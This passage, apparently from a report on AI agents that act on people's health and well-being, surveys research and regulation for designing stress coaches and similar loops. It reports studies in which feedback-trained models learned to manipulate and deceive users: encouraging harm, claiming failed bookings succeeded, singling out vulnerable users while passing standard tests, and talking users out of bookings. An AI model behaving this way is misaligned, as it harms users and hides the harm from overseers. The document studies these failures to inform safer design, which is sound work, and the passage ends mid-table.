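Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. The usual theory gives an agent one fixed reward function. Theirs makes the reward depend on θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an outcome. Each action can change both the situation and θ. The designer then has to choose whose judgement counts, and two obvious choices are

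real-time total = Σ R(θₜ), initial total = Σ R(θ₀).

The real-time total scores each step by the standards the person holds at that step, while the initial total scores every step by the standards they held at the start. In the choir example, leaving scores 60 by the real-time total and 20 by the initial total.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the total of these scores, each based on Bob's preferences at the time, will always show him conspiracy theories in any run of more than two steps. Looking further ahead could correct the agent's choice in the earlier concert example, but here it makes the agent worse because the later gains have more time to outweigh the first loss. Shortening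 the horizon removes some incentives to influence people but can create others.

Using the initial total has a different fault, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of today, which includes some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

Bob's numbers don't show that the influence was bad. A singer with stage fright might hate practising in front of friends the first time (−100) and value it ever after (+100). The numbers are the same, but most people would call it good coaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone may not be enough to identify the right objective. Each of the eight objectives they compared either rewarded undesirable influence or was so restrictive that in many settings it ruled out everything except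 doing nothing.

For a stress coach, a workable compromise is to give credit for a lasting change only if the person asked for it beforehand and still approves of it afterwards, knowing how it came about. Under this rule, the coach gets credit for curing stage fright but not for the loss of the choir. A real drawback is that the coach gets no credit for changing Charlie's mind until he asks for help with it.

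### Blocking a causal path through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid having to decide which wants are good. They remove the agent's incentive to change them. A suggestion from a stress coach can improve its score along at least three causal paths:

- Suggestion → slow breathing → calmer body → lower stress score.
- Suggestion → the singer cares less about singing → fewer rehearsals → lower stress score.
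- Suggestion → the singer tires of exercises → milder answers → better rating.

An agent has an incentive to control anything that lies on a path from its action to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues call part of a situation "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. What a person cares about fits that description, and so does how they answer questions. Their method blocks every path that runs through the delicate part. It scores an action a as

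U(a) = reward(a, Z under ā),

where Z is the delicate part and ā is a default action, such as staying silent. Everything else responds to the action, but the calculation sets the singer's wants and answering habits to what they would have been if the coach had said nothing.

Here is how three suggestions would score, again with invented figures, if the designer protects everything that the singer wants and believes.

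| Suggestion | Fall in stress from a calmer body | Fall from changed wants or beliefs | Ordinary score | Score with the path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathe slowly before the rehearsal | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The choir isn't worth the trouble | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| A pounding heart before a solo is harmless | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Under the blocked score, the coach does best by suggesting breathing exercises rather than talking the singer out of the choir, as it would under the ordinary score. But the blocked score also gives almost no credit for teaching the singer that a pounding heart is harmless, which could be the most useful thing the coach does. If the singer has asked for help with that fear, the designer can leave it unprotected and protect only how much they care about singing. The fear and the caring may be hard to separate, since one way to stop fearing a solo is to stop caring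 how it goes.

An agent built with this method still responds to changes it didn't cause. In a demonstration, an agent earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, which a person is blocking, and 1 point for going the long way while the ice cream melts. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent goes the long way, but takes the short path if the person falls in by accident. A coach built this way would adapt if the singer left the choir for their own reasons, but would gain nothing by causing the departure.

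The blocked score is hard to estimate. A randomised trial measures a suggestion's total effect, and Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't isolate the effect along chosen paths without further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing that part at its present value. Nobody can reliably simulate what a singer wants, so a coach would probably have to freeze the singer's wants at the latest goal record, and the estimate would get worse as the record aged.

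Even a perfect estimate removes only the agent's incentive to change the person, and the agent may still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, which occurred even when recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the protected part of the person's state is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Someone who receives several messages a day about their stress may not be stable in this sense.

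### Training on simulated approval

The examples so far depend on the assumption that an agent would find the harmful strategy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The 28 scenarios fell into four groups: talking about a personal problem, booking a ticket, deciding whether to try something harmful, and discussing politics.

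Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged users' drug use or violence when they seemed to want encouragement, left out the risks of actions they were considering, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then had only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harm as good for the user.

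The remedies worked only in part. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data changed the behaviour little, but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenarios, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

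These results come from models that are now several generations old, in conversations of only one or two turns. No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how many people are exploitable. The models also wrote their own messages. An app that uses ratings to choose from a fixed list of exercises, as RELAX does, has much less room to manipulate anyone.

Later work supports the concern, with exceptions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. For one model, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% as the posts became more popular. The second model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so training for approval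 doesn't always increase deception. Real people chose the second model's post-training sales pitches 56.2% of the time, which suggests that tactics learned on simulated audiences can work on human ones.

Commercial chatbots have had a milder form of the problem. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as evidence that optimising for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests.

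People's approval is also a poor way to detect that an agent is misleading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their power to mislead, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. A health agent should have the same instruction, though it wouldn't prevent the selective truth about the singer's sleep.

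### When a chatbot and a person amplify each other

The manipulation in those experiments came from training, but a chatbot can also strengthen a harmful belief within a conversation, without further training, by agreeing with it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the person voices a fear, the chatbot validates it, the person becomes more certain, and their next message pushes the chatbot further in the same direction. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

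Dohnány and colleagues cite press accounts of delusions, suicide and attempted homicide linked to chatbots, and two of these researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics. Many of the people in such reports already had a mental health condition, according to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025). Case reports like these show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

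Dohnány and colleagues also simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played an office worker whose coworkers had gone to lunch without them and another played the chatbot. The researchers gave each a personality, and designed some of the chatbot's personalities to reinforce paranoia. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message. More paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the worker's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the worker's paranoia predicted the chatbot's slightly more strongly (0.450).

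Even when the coefficients in both directions are positive, whether paranoia keeps escalating also depends on how much of each speaker's paranoia carries over from their own previous message. In a simple linear model with these coefficients and equal carry-over on both sides, paranoia keeps growing only if the carry-over exceeds about 0.59. The simulation also shows only how one language model responds to another, and Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their proposal speculative.

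Controlled studies with people have mixed results. Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment by Heffner and colleagues in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's mood ratings. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's existing views. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This is evidence against a general tendency for chatbots to strengthen whatever people believe, but it is less informative about someone who is frightened, isolated and talking to a chatbot for hours every night.

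A wearable could add the person's physical reactions to this loop. Suppose the agent mistakes the effects of a strong coffee for stress and tells the person that they seem tense. They start to worry, their heart rate rises, and the next reading appears to confirm the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens. EmBot, the chatbot that asks people to confirm detected stress, first tells them what it has detected, which may suggest the answer. A simple precaution is to ask "How are you?" before mentioning the reading, which would give the agent more independent evidence. The agent should also give less weight to any report or heart rate that follows its own suggestion.

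### Emotional dependence on AI companions

Attachment is easier to study than delusion because researchers can ethically randomise some of its causes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the person. Relationship-seeking versions increased every measure of attachment, as did emotional conversations compared with political ones. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model, not the most extreme one. The quality of the relationship declined over the four weeks, which suggests that people can grow attached to something they find less and less rewarding.

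*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that in a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people's dependence on a chatbot varied with the type of conversation and with whether they used text or voice. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. Dohnány and colleagues note that heavy use correlated with loneliness and dependence in this trial and a related study, mainly because of the most isolated participants. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

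Attachment can also have benefits. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites a 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who reviewed sleep research) that linked attachment to greater well-being but also to a less clear sense of self. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't show which came first. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which draws on companion users' own conversations, one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Taking the companion away could harm such a person, so an agent should not treat all attachment as a fault to correct.

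If a person became dependent on a stress coach, most dashboards would show success, because the person would use it daily, rate it warmly and be less stressed while it was running. A designer can discourage dependence by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each prompt, as Oralytics does, and by scoring a calm week with few prompts higher than a calm week with many. As in the Oralytics simulations, the designer should judge the agent by how the person is doing, not by its reward after the penalties.

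### What eight weeks of covert persuasion changed

The best evidence against fears of gradual, hidden influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

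| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had roughly ten times the effect on the first measure. An effect that large is consistent with other work. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for example, AI beat champion debaters at changing minds and raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. But Velez and colleagues argue that such studies probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside an experiment can leave a conversation meant to persuade them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign that the effects measured in studies have appeared in the real world.

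The result is a reason to expect less influence from an assistant that slips arguments into ordinary conversation. It applies less well to a stress coach. The covert chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, while a stress coach's job is to discuss the person's state every day. The person has also invited the coach's advice, so it doesn't need to hide that it is trying to change their behaviour.

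Farquhar and colleagues suggest that years of exposure to opposing arguments could make political views relatively stable. A person's belief about whether they are stressed this afternoon hasn't been challenged in that way, and a sensor reading may seem more authoritative than an argument. People's choices do seem easier to change when they have no settled opinion. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), a chatbot that promoted the worse of two index funds cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. However, the chatbot promoted the fund openly, so the large effect may be due as much to the method as to the subject.

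An average can also hide a vulnerable minority. If 2% of participants were highly susceptible and half of them changed their answer, while nobody else did, the average shift would be 1 percentage point. There is no evidence that this happened, but the average can't rule it out. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn to single out a group of that size.

The attachment experiment is more relevant here, because it measured feelings over weeks of regular use and found an effect. The designer of a stress coach therefore has more reason to worry that people will come to rely on the agent than that it will secretly argue them out of their convictions. The singer might be harder to talk out of the choir than assumed in the invented figures, but could still become unable to face a rehearsal without the coach.

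## Setting limits, fallback modes and human override

Penalties, goal records and blocked causal paths are meant to make an agent prefer good actions. But an agent that has misread the person can still prefer a bad one, so designers also need limits that hold whatever the agent prefers.

Makers of medical devices have worked on such limits for years. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust it by delivering or removing energy, drugs, liquids or gas. The FDA also refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for designing and testing the controllers in these devices. The 2020 edition (IEC, 2020) covers adaptive controllers and neural networks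 as well as simpler types. The FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, but it asks manufacturers to describe how they trained and tested a learned controller.

Both documents concern devices, but their safeguards suit any agent that acts on a person. They are easiest to follow in the order they apply to a decision: checking the signal, then consent, then the proposed action; acting; watching the response; and falling back or calling a human if something is wrong.

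### Checking the signal

The software should first check each reading and reject any that is too old, too noisy or physically impossible. Marks and colleagues call these "trust checks" in their account of a spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain. The stimulator measures how the nerves respond to each pulse and uses the result to set the strength of the next. A broken wire, an airport scanner or an induction cooktop can corrupt the measurement. The designer also has to decide what the device does with an impossible reading, such as a response of negative size.

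An agent also needs a rule for missing data, because a gap in a wearable's readings doesn't show whether the person is calm or distressed. Ding and colleagues point out that the gap may come from a flat battery, a lost connection, a person who has taken the device off on purpose, or a real change in routine.

Signal checks catch bad data but miss incorrect readings that look normal, such as those from the biased sensor in case F06. They also can't distinguish a fast pulse caused by fear from one caused by coffee.

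### Consent and the set of permitted actions

Next, the agent should rule out anything the person has not agreed to. Ding and colleagues build this into the way the agent chooses. The agent predicts how each action would affect several outcomes, such as benefit, autonomy and relationships. It then selects

a* ∈ ParetoArgmax E[U(Y, G)], for a in A.

Here Y stands for the future outcomes, G for the person's goals, and U for a list of scores, one for each outcome. A is the set of permitted actions, which must meet conditions on consent, scope, safety, uncertainty, reversibility and when to involve a human. "ParetoArgmax" means the actions in A that no other action in A beats on one score without losing on another. The agent can always do nothing, ask a question or refer the person to someone else.

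A more familiar approach lets the agent consider every possible action but subtracts a penalty from the scores of harmful ones. For example, a stress coach could consider messaging the person's manager to ask for a day off, even though the person has never allowed this.

| Action | Predicted benefit | Penalty | Net score | In the permitted set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
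| Suggest a breathing exercise | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Message the manager | 30 | 20 | 10 | No |

With the penalty, the coach messages the manager. A penalty of 25 would prevent this, but a predicted benefit of 40 would outweigh even that penalty. With the permitted set, the coach never compares the message with the other two actions, whatever its predicted benefit. This matters because the prediction may be wrong, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest predicted benefit will tend to pick actions whose benefits it has overestimated.

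Penalties still suit minor burdens that people weigh against benefits, such as the annoyance of one more message. A designer could use the permitted set to enforce consent and prevent serious harm, and use penalties to limit nuisance.

The framework leaves more choices open than the formula suggests. Silence always interrupts the person least, so a breathing exercise can never be better on every measure, and both remain options. Ding and colleagues say that a rule approved by the person must then choose between them, but that rule still has to weigh one outcome against another.

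Software can also enforce some of these conditions more reliably than others. A program can check whether the person has agreed to messages to their manager, provided the list of what they've agreed to is kept, like the goal record, in a file the agent can't edit. But safety and uncertainty are estimates, and an agent that wrongly judges an action to be safe will allow it. A strict consent rule can also block help in an emergency, because someone who has collapsed can't agree to a phone call, so the agent has to ask about emergencies in advance. Ding and colleagues present a framework without a trial, so it is unknown how often it would prevent harm or keep an agent silent when it should have helped.

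### Limits on the action itself

A permitted type of action can still be too strong or too frequent. The FDA suggests limiting the smallest and largest dose, how fast the dose can change, how far the body may overshoot the target, and the total given over time, including treatment that the body has yet to respond to. For example, a machine that delivers oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never let the oxygen fall below 21%, about the share in ordinary air. The epilepsy implant described earlier also limits the number of stimulation episodes per day. Minimum intervals between actions, which also damp swings, belong at this step.

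Numerical limits need supporting evidence. In Parkinson's disease, clinicians can find the stimulation strength at which a person's symptoms ease and the strength at which side effects begin, then keep the stimulator between the two. The FDA warns that if a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour, a device that applies the same decision table more often may not be equally safe. Similarly, a trial that offered an exercise once a day provides little evidence about a stress coach that offers it six times a day.

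Marks and colleagues recommend separating the "intelligence layer", which interprets data and plans treatment, from the layer that enforces limits and fallback modes. A developer can then update the model without changing the limits, and a mistaken model can't override them. Sarkar's simulated insulin controller had a fixed safety layer of this kind. Several of the researchers behind this advice know neurostimulators well but are not neutral about them, because they work for, or own shares in, companies that make them.

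An action within a device's limits can still be inappropriate. In case E04, nearly every bolus was within the pump's limits, but the girl needed a new infusion set. Limits on one device also don't account for what other devices do. Two apps that each send at most four prompts a day can together send eight. The FDA asks medical device manufacturers to study how loops that people may use together affect each other.

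### Watching the response

After the agent acts, it should compare the result with what it expected. It has to monitor its own actions as well as the person's state because, as the FDA explains, a controller can hold a reading steady by giving more and more treatment. The person's condition can then worsen unnoticed, since the reading never triggers an alarm. One warning sign is a drug dose that stays at its maximum for longer than expected. Another, for a stress coach, is a score that looks normal only because the person now does five exercises a day instead of one.

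This requires a record. In the final draft of the standard's second amendment, IEC (2020) requires equipment to log at least four things:

- the target
- the controller's output or the treatment it delivers
- the measurement the controller is trying to change
- any other measurement of the patient that the controller uses

The FDA would also have the log include mode changes, human interventions and anything people enter. In E04, such a log would have shown dose after dose with little effect on glucose. For a language-model agent, the log also needs a copy of the text the agent read before each decision, including its own notes, because a false note can change a dose as much as a false reading can.

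Logs help only if someone reads them. Marks and colleagues describe the clinician as a human "on the loop", who sets the limits, checks the records and responds to alerts. They stress that automation doesn't reduce this responsibility, though it may reduce how often the clinician has to step in. Someone who buys a stress-coaching app usually has nobody in that role.

### Choosing a fallback

The FDA defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The right fallback mode depends on what happens to the person without treatment.

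| System | Fault | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy implant | Battery too low | Stops stimulating and stops detecting seizures |
| Adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease | Interference in the brain signal | Constant stimulation |
| Spinal cord stimulator | Interference in the nerve signal | Fixed stimulation |
| Drug-delivery device in the FDA's example | Sensor disconnected | Drug continues at a preset level, and the device notifies the user |
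| Stress coach | No usable readings | Silence, with exercises available on request |

The last row is a suggestion, and the others come from Marks and colleagues or the FDA.

The designer has to decide how long the signal must stay good before automatic control restarts. The FDA also wants the device to prompt the user to enter any treatment given while automatic control was off. If a person injects three units of insulin by hand while a sensor is down, a controller with no record of that dose may give it again.

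A fallback can't help with a fault that the device fails to detect. Its preset dose suits an average hour, so it can also be wrong if the fault occurs in an unusual one.

### A stress coach on a bad afternoon

Suppose a coach follows these rules, with invented figures:

- Discard sensor data after 10 minutes. After a gap, wait for 10 minutes of clean readings before acting.
- Offer a breathing exercise when the stress score reaches 70, at most three times a day and at least two hours apart.
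- If the score stays above 80 for 30 minutes after a prompt, ask once whether the person wants to talk to a friend they have chosen. Contact the friend only if the person says yes.
- If the person writes that they may be in danger, show emergency contacts and offer a trained human immediately, whatever the other limits.

| Time | Score | What the coach does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 73 | Offers an exercise, the first of three |
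| 12:20 | 75 | Offers the second |
| 14:05 | 74 | Waits, because two hours have not passed |
| 14:15 | No reading since 14:05 | Discards the old data, enters the fallback and shows a small "no signal" mark |
| 14:20 | None | Stays silent, although the two hours are over |
| 14:40 | 78 | Waits for 10 minutes of clean readings |
| 14:50 | 82 | Offers the third exercise |
| 15:20 | 88 | Asks whether the person wants to talk to their friend |

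Without the expiry rule, the coach would have used its last prompt at 14:20, based on a reading that was 15 minutes old. The wait after 14:40 guards against false readings while the watch settles back on the wrist, but a strap that stays loose could produce a steady false score that passes the check.

By 15:20 the score is at its highest and the coach has no prompts left. If the question about the friend counted towards the daily cap, the coach couldn't ask it just when the rule requires it. The question therefore needs a separate allowance, which in this example is once a day.

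Suppose the person replies that their team is in extra time in a cup final. The coach has mistaken excitement for distress, but the only result is one unnecessary question. An automatic call would have alarmed the friend needlessly. If the person doesn't reply, the coach still shouldn't call, because a high score is poor evidence of danger. This means that someone in serious trouble who can't type gets no help. To cover that case, a designer needs a suitable sensor, such as a fall detector, and the person's agreement beforehand.

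### A stop control that works when people need it

Holding a magnet within an inch of the epilepsy implant suspends treatment, and removing it restarts treatment, unless a clinician has disabled this feature. Nobody has to find a menu or remember to turn the implant back on. A stress coach should instead stay off until the person turns it on again, because going without it does little harm.

The stop control should also bypass the language model. NeuroLoop's model can insist on a protocol, and a model that receives "stop" as an ordinary message could reply with a reason to continue. A person in distress should not have to persuade the software to stop. The control should work offline too.

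When a fallback depends on a human response, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. A sleeping user may not react for several hours, so an overnight fallback must be safe without any response, or the alarm must reach someone who is awake or will wake up, such as a parent.

Too many alerts can cause people to miss the important ones. The detector in the earlier example raised about 18 false alarms a day, and most people would silence a phone that did that. They might then miss a warning on the same phone that their insulin pump has failed. The agent should send alerts only for events that require the person to act, and it can log everything else.

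The FDA also warns that users may check a reliable device less often, trust its output without verifying it, lose track of what it is doing and forget how to do the job themselves. If the device fails overnight, a person who hasn't calculated an insulin dose for a year may have to do it. Occasional practice at calculating doses would help.

Stopping insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, so a single button that stops everything is a bad design. One control should end the automatic changes and return the pump to its preset basal rate. Another, for use when glucose is low, should suspend all insulin, with a time limit and an alarm so that the suspension doesn't last all night.

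Even the preset rate can be unsafe. If the sensor fails just after a large dose, glucose may already be falling, and more insulin will push it lower. The FDA advises showing the user how much drug the device has delivered, the recent measurements and why it switched modes. For insulin, the screen should also prompt the user to do a blood test. Low glucose can cause confusion, which may make it hard for the user to operate the controls, so this is another reason to let a trusted carer take over.

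When a language model loses control of a pump, the pump must stop following the model's last command. In a design like the combined controller that Li and colleagues tested, pressing stop should immediately cancel any temporary basal rate the model has set.

### US rules for wellness products

In the United States, most stress coaches don't have to follow any of this advice. A coach that only sends messages may not be a medical device, and it falls outside the FDA's definition of a closed-loop device because it delivers neither energy nor a drug.

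The FDA revised its policy on low-risk wellness products on January 6, 2026. The law firm Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the legal definition of a medical device excludes software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Equipment with the same purpose can still be a device, but the FDA generally chooses not to enforce its requirements for devices in such cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the agency takes the same approach to low-risk products that link a healthy lifestyle to a reduced risk of certain chronic diseases.

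The revised policy explicitly includes wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists heart rate variability, blood pressure and blood glucose among the values that noninvasive products may estimate under it. Among other conditions, the results must serve only wellness, pose no safety risk and not replace an authorised medical device. According to Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, the policy is looser than the FDA's position in July 2025, when it sent the wearable company WHOOP a warning letter about a blood-pressure feature.

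The policy doesn't specifically address AI, and the Congressional Research Service warns that developers and consumers may not know when it covers an AI-enabled product. A discussion paper that FDA (2026) published in August asks for comments on how to assess and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, but it sets no rules. Two papers in the medical journal JAMA have raised the possibility that low-risk consumer health technology needs more scrutiny, according to RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*.

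For now, a company can sell a stress coach for relaxation without showing the FDA that its fallback works, but a company selling an agent that doses insulin cannot. FDA review has limits, since Marks and colleagues report very high rates of adverse events and recalls among automated insulin systems already on the market.

### European bans on manipulation and emotion recognition

Two bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act apply to agents of this kind, with or without a medical claim. Both have been in force since February 2, 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

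The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must materially distort their behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The rule applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, which matters for an agent that learns its tactics from feedback. But the harm threshold is high. A coach that used a selective truth to talk a singer out of a choir might not reach it, while one that talked someone out of taking essential medicine probably would.

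The second bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Consent is not an exception. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data and reads the exceptions narrowly, so general monitoring of stress at work doesn't qualify as a health or safety measure. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under this interpretation, so the ban doesn't cover detecting that a driver is tired.

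An employer in the EU who gave staff an earpiece like EarStreAM would therefore take a serious legal risk, even with good intentions, and so would a university that gave its students stress-tracking agents. The law is less clear about an employee who buys a stress-tracking app and uses it privately at work. The Act exempts personal use from operators' duties, but the ban also covers selling a system for the prohibited purpose. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk, which brings separate duties, such as human oversight, that start later.

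## Testing the loop before and after release

An agent can follow all of these rules and still fail to help anyone, so the developer has to test it. Developers usually start with tests that can't hurt anybody and end with ordinary use.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Whether the agent interprets past readings correctly | How a person would have responded to a different action |
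| Simulator with injected faults | Whether the agent handles known faults as intended | How real people respond, or what happens in faults nobody thought of |
| Silent operation (the agent recommends but doesn't act) | Whether it copes with live data, and when it would interrupt | What its actions would do |
| Supervised use | Whether its proposals are sensible and people can work with it | Whether it is safe without the supervisor |
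| Randomised trial | Whether it helps on average, compared with an alternative | Rare harms |
| Monitoring after release | Rare faults and gradual changes | Whether the agent caused them, unless some randomisation continues |

Developers often skip the later steps, even for medical devices. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 FDA-cleared AI devices. The researchers could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial.

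### Replaying recorded data

Replay works well for testing how an agent interprets data, such as whether it detects that a watch strap was loose, but badly for testing how its actions affect a person. Suppose a person's stress score was 74 at 3 p.m., an older app suggested a walk, and the score fell to 60. A new agent would have suggested a breathing exercise, but the record doesn't show how that would have changed the score, because the person didn't do the exercise.

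Statisticians can partly get around this if the old app made some of its choices at random. They give more weight to records in which it happened to do what the new agent would do. Each decision multiplies a record's weight by

π_new(a∣h) / π_old(a∣h).

If the old app prompted people half the time and the new agent would prompt them 90% of the time, each prompt in a person's record multiplies that record's weight by 1.8, and each decision not to prompt multiplies it by 0.2. After ten decisions, a few records carry nearly all the weight, and records from 500 people provide about as much information as records from four.

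*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) replayed hospital records to test a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The paper estimated that the system would outperform the clinicians by 0.214 on an outcome scale from −1 to 1. But after weighting, the 500 test patients counted as only 1.9 patients. Even for a model trained to imitate the clinicians, the count was only 2.46, because small differences from the clinicians' choices multiply over a hospital stay. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a separate model's predictions of what would have happened.

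An average can also hide harm to some users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used logs from a working health coach to compare policies. Heavy use of the coach's software tools gave the best average result, but it made results worse for users with low literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. The developers hadn't logged the probability of each action and had to reconstruct it, which may have biased the estimates.

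*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a model on the logs to simulate what would follow a new agent's actions. This avoids importance weights, but the simulated response is still a guess where the logs contain no similar action.

### BALMS and the limits of prediction

*BALMS* (Wu, Pillai and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that uses replay to test whether language-model agents can infer well-being from long sensor records. Each agent received one or two weeks of data and predicted the person's self-rating for a given day. The researchers combined five language models with four ways of handling the data. One put the whole record in the prompt, two retrieved relevant parts of the person's history, and one wrote code to analyse the record. They ran each combination with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 40 results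 per dataset.

| Dataset | People and devices | Rating | Average error of a constant guess | Lowest agent error | Results that beat the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiversityOne | 782 students in eight countries, with phones, for 28 days (the test used only the Mongolian group) | Mood | 0.58 | 0.41 | 9 of 40 |
| PMData | 16 people with Fitbits, for five months | Stress | 0.48 | 0.45 | 3 of 40 |
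| GLOBEM | 497 students with phones and Fitbits, in ten-week periods over four years | Anxiety | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 of 40 |

Most agents did worse than the constant guess, which ignores the sensors and always predicts the average rating in the training data. Errors are in points on each questionnaire's own scale. The strongest model tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. A constant guess is also hard to beat on average error when people give similar answers most days, though it would be useless to a coach because it never identifies a bad day.

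More data helped only if the agent could select from it. In a test with one of the models, putting a longer history in the prompt increased the error, but retrieving similar past days reduced the error on PMData by about 29% as the history grew. Many of the open models also wrote fluent explanations that rarely pointed to the relevant stretch of data.

Wu and colleagues note that BALMS doesn't test interventions, and even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is safe to act. An agent might correctly predict that a person will be very stressed before every job interview without knowing whether a breathing exercise would calm them or make them late. It would also have learned the person's habits when no agent was interrupting them, and those habits may change once it starts. Average error also treats a one-point overestimate the same as a one-point underestimate, although missing a crisis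 is much worse than interrupting someone unnecessarily.

### A fault test for a stress coach

A simulator can show what would happen if the agent acted differently, at least for a simulated person, and it lets the developer introduce faults deliberately. SweetBench did this for insulin delivery, with leaking infusion sets and faulty sensors.

The test below is for the stress coach from the earlier example, under the same rules. The simulated person has a true stress level that the coach can't see. All the thresholds are invented.

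| Fault | How to inject it | Expected behaviour | Measurable sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
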